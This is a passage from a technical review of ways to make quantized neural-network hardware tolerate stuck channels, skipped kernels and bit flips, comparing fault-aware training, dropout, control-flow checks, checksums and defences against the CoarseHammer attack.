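| Pairing | Accuracy if the first unit breaks | Accuracy if the second breaks |
|---|---|---|
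| A with B, C with D | 75% | 78% |
| A with C, B with D | 70% | 79% |
| A with D, B with C | 77% | 76% |

The third pairing is best because its worst case is 76%. With 64 channels there are too many pairings to list, so Gambardella and colleagues used integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination under fixed rules. The rule here is that every channel has exactly one partner.

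They tried this on the first layer of the 1-bit network, with both channels of the broken unit stuck at −1. The best pairing raised the worst-case accuracy from 74.82% to 76.70%, reducing the largest loss from 4.40 to 2.52 points. At the speed they report for their FPGA, testing all 2,016 possible pairs takes about ten minutes. They give no result for the middle layers, where single stuck channels do the most damage.

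Reordering separates channels that are harmful when they fail together, but it cannot help much with a channel that is harmful when it fails alone. A designer can therefore first triplicate the channels whose individual failures do the most harm, then find the best pairing for the rest.

### Training with faults

Zahid and colleagues changed the training but not the hardware. Their fault-aware training adds a step after a layer's activation or pooling. With probability p, this step sets a whole channel to one of the values a fault could fix it at. If p is 5% and the channels have one bit, each channel has a 2.5% chance of being fixed at −1 and the same chance of being fixed at +1 for each training picture. Training then favours weights that give the right answer even when a channel is wrong.

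Holding channels at fixed values in only one layer per pass through the training data worked better than doing so in all layers at once. The table compares the one-layer version with standard training. The worst case is the lowest accuracy with any one channel stuck at any of its values.

| Network (weights / channel values) | Standard, no fault | Standard, worst case | Fault-aware, no fault | Fault-aware, worst case |
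|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 bit / 1 bit | 84.57% | 50.83% | 85.07% | 81.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 bit / 2 bits | 87.46% | 64.41% | 88.31% | 84.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 bits / 2 bits | 88.25% | 67.98% | 88.96% | 86.07% |
| ImageNet, low precision | 54.16% | 22.80% | 54.19% | 49.92% |

Zahid and colleagues injected the CIFAR-10 errors on an FPGA and simulated the ImageNet ones on graphics processors. Fault-aware training took no more passes through the data than standard training, and the finished network needs no extra hardware. The training also made the networks slightly more accurate when there were no faults, probably because it discourages overfitting. But with p at 15%, the fault-free accuracy of the 1-bit network fell to 84.25%, just below its accuracy after standard training.

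The gain in the first row is larger than is typical because one channel in layer 1 of the network with standard training is unusually harmful when stuck. Even in the other layers, though, a stuck channel lowered that network's accuracy by up to 8.24 points, compared with at most 3.81 points in any layer of the fault-aware network.

Fault-aware training also reduces the need for extra copies. To keep the worst-case error of the network with two-bit weights at 13.84%, a designer must triplicate 278 channels after standard training but only two after fault-aware training. A version trained with p at 10% needs no triplication, since its worst-case error is 13.34%.

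### Is ordinary dropout enough?

Channel dropout resembles fault-aware training, but it always sets the chosen channels to zero and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. In Zahid and colleagues' direct comparison, dropout gave higher worst-case accuracy in four of five CIFAR-10 networks. But they also report better results for fault-aware training with other values of p. Compared with the best of these, dropout gave higher worst-case accuracy in only three networks, by less than half a point each time.

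Dropout protects against large stuck values, which is surprising because training never exposed the network to them. Zahid and colleagues do not explain why. Dropout may keep the next layer's weight on each channel small, so that even a large stuck value would add little to that layer's sums.

Dropout was less effective against a broken link between layers, which holds one pixel position constant in every channel. In the network with one-bit weights and two-bit channel values, the worst such fault reduced accuracy to 64.93% with standard training, 82.48% with dropout and 86.55% with training that included the same fault. A designer who knows how the hardware is likely to fail should therefore simulate that failure during training.

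Training a network to resist a different kind of disturbance can even make faults more harmful. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a network with three convolutional layers on handwritten digits, using either standard training or adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to force wrong answers. They then simulated faults by setting random weights to zero. The networks with adversarial training began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than those with standard training, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were zero.

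They also pruned the adversarially trained networks to see whether smaller networks were more fragile, and found no consistent effect. With 40% of the remaining weights set to zero, accuracy averaged 70% without pruning, 94% after pruning 40% of the weights and 72% after pruning 80%. Each average comes from five runs. The unpruned networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the standard error of their average is about 14 points, which is too large to tell whether moderate pruning helped.

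The experiment also provides little evidence about silenced kernels, because nearly every kernel in the network's first layer keeps some of its weights. Each of these kernels has nine weights, so if 40% of all weights are zero, the chance that all nine weights in a kernel are zero is 0.4⁹, or about 0.03%.

### Rebuilding damaged values while the network runs

The section on large networks showed that the information in a channel is often available from its neighbours, but a faulty device does not use it. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) describes a way for the device to reconstruct faulty values from the remaining ones. During training, a penalty forces about 95% of each layer's signal into combinations of at most 32 fixed wave patterns. When the network runs, the device fits these patterns to each row of weights and to each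 layer's outputs. It flags any value far from the fit, repeats the fit without the flagged values, and replaces them with values from the second fit.

Ma and Bloom simulated clusters of flipped bits in 8-bit networks that predict quantities rather than classes. Turning on the repair reduced the excess error by about 23% beyond what fault-aware training had achieved. The networks were fully connected, and the simulated faults corrupted stored weights and biases rather than disabling units.

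The repair would probably miss many silenced units. It flags only values that differ from the fit by more than about 42% of the row's maximum, so a unit that normally outputs a third of that maximum could drop to zero without being flagged.

### Protections on a microcontroller

Gaine and colleagues recommend clearing the working memory between pictures, but they did not test this. It would prevent the memory effect, in which the network repeats its previous answer after a skipped kernel. It would not restore the missing channels, so the accuracy of a network that loses nearly all of its first layer would still be close to chance. If a program reuses the same memory for several layers, it must also clear that memory before each layer, or a skipped kernel could leave values there from another layer of the same run.

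The only protection tested, and only in simulation, was a limit on neuron outputs. The program reset a neuron's bias whenever its output went beyond ±2,048, which restored accuracy after a false bias. The limit would not catch a skipped kernel, because that leaves a zero or an old value, and both fall within any sensible limit.

Checking the program's path, a method called control-flow integrity, suits skipped kernels better. It compares the steps the program has taken with those it should have taken. A minimal version for the loop over kernels would add 1 to a separate counter whenever a kernel finishes. After an early exit at kernel 17, this counter stands at 17 instead of 32. If a fault repeats the line k = k + 1 and so skips kernel 6, the loop's own counter ends as usual, but the separate one reaches only 31. When the count is wrong, the device can compute the layer again.

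Gaine and colleagues call such schemes promising but did not test one. They warn that local checks throughout a long inference program could slow it too much. Counting finished kernels adds very little overhead, but it does not detect a skipped instruction inside a kernel's arithmetic.

A program can also tolerate a skipped instruction without detecting it. Running "t = k + 1" twice has the same result as running it once, so if the program contains two copies, skipping either one does no harm. Some instructions need a longer replacement because repeating them changes the result. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* simulated every possible single skip in programs protected this way on a Cortex-M3 processor and confirmed that the method works. A fully protected program takes about three times as long to run.

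Protecting only the loop over kernels would add much less computation. In the clothing network, about a dozen instructions control this loop for each kernel, or roughly 350 for the first layer, while that layer's kernels perform about 226,000 multiplications. But a pulse that skips several instructions in a row could skip both copies of a duplicated instruction.

Another option is to run the whole network twice and compare the answers. *SNIFF* (2020) suggests randomising the timing so that an attacker struggles to cause the same fault in both runs. It also considers hardware sensors, which detect disturbances without any change to the network. Copying the circuit does not fully protect against a deliberate attack, because precise equipment can inject identical faults into several copies at once (*DeepBaR*, 2024).

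### Why a check on the weights misses a skipped kernel

A checksum is a short number computed from stored data, and it usually changes if the data changes. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) reports that the RADAR defence detects 96.1% of the bit flips in ResNet-18's weights with less than 1% more computation. But skipping a kernel leaves every stored weight unchanged, so the checksum still matches. Checking which steps the program runs can catch a skipped kernel but not altered weights, because altered weights don't change the steps.

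Velčický and colleagues make the weights harder to alter by storing each one as a longer code, so that changing it to another valid weight takes several bit flips. Simulated attacks on 8-bit networks then needed 11 to 12 times as many flips. The codes take at least 50% more memory and do not protect against skipped kernels. They also rely on a decoding program, which Velčický and colleagues assume the attacker cannot disturb.

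A checksum on a layer's output can detect both a skipped kernel and some hardware faults. The output channels of a layer must add up to what a single kernel would compute if its weights were the sums of all the layer's weights:

Σ_k y_k(i, j) = Σ_k b_k + Σ_c Σ_m Σ_n W(c, m, n) · x_c(i + m, j + n)

where W(c, m, n) = Σ_k w_k(c, m, n). The device computes this extra kernel separately and compares the two sides before ReLU. Suppose three kernels should output 5, 7 and −2, so the extra kernel outputs 10. If the program skips the second kernel and leaves a zero, the channels add up to 3, and the mismatch reveals the fault. For a layer with 32 kernels, the extra one adds about 3% more multiplications.

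*GCN-ABFT* (2024) applies this principle, known as algorithm-based fault tolerance, to networks that process graphs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) applies it to selected layers of language models, because checking every layer requires too many extra memory accesses.

The table shows what each protection should catch, judging by how it works.

| Protection | Kernel skipped once | Permanently broken unit | Altered weight or bias |
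|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum on stored parameters | Misses it | Misses it if the stored values are intact | Detects it if the checksum covers that parameter |
| Check of the program's path | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Second run on the same hardware | Detects it if the answers differ | Misses it | Misses it |
| Checksum on the output | Detects it | Detects wrong sums, but not faults in later steps | Detects it only if W comes from undamaged weights |
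| Three copies and a vote | Corrects it | Corrects it | Corrects it only if each copy has its own parameters |

### Defences against CoarseHammer

Abumandour and colleagues tested two defences against CoarseHammer, an attack that flips random bits in a network's 32-bit parameters. Most checks on stored parameters cover only the weights, so they would not detect bits flipped in the biases.

The first defence, range restriction, clips each layer's output at the largest value seen on a sample of training images. In simulated attacks, it left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged in all six convolutional networks. An 8-bit network already clips its channels, and in 91% of the layers the new limits matched the existing ones. A flipped bias usually pushes a whole channel to the limit, and clipping leaves it there. Stricter limits for each channel helped only ResNet-50, where the success rate fell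 from 89.8% to 66.5%. In the other five networks, the rate stayed at 96.8% or higher.

Gaine and colleagues' limit worked better partly because it reset the false value instead of clipping it to the largest allowed value. A similar defence for kernels could silence any channel that stays at its limit across the whole picture. A silenced channel is usually less harmful than a saturated one, but this defence could also silence a healthy channel that responds strongly to a uniform picture.

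The second defence is a shadow model, a smaller network that checks the main one. If their answers differ, the device runs the main network again. After 20 flips in each of the two networks, the defence flagged over 96% of inputs but could not restore the correct answers, because the second run used the same damaged biases. To recover, the device would have to reload the parameters from an undamaged copy. A skipped kernel affects only one run and leaves the stored parameters intact, so the second run would normally be correct.
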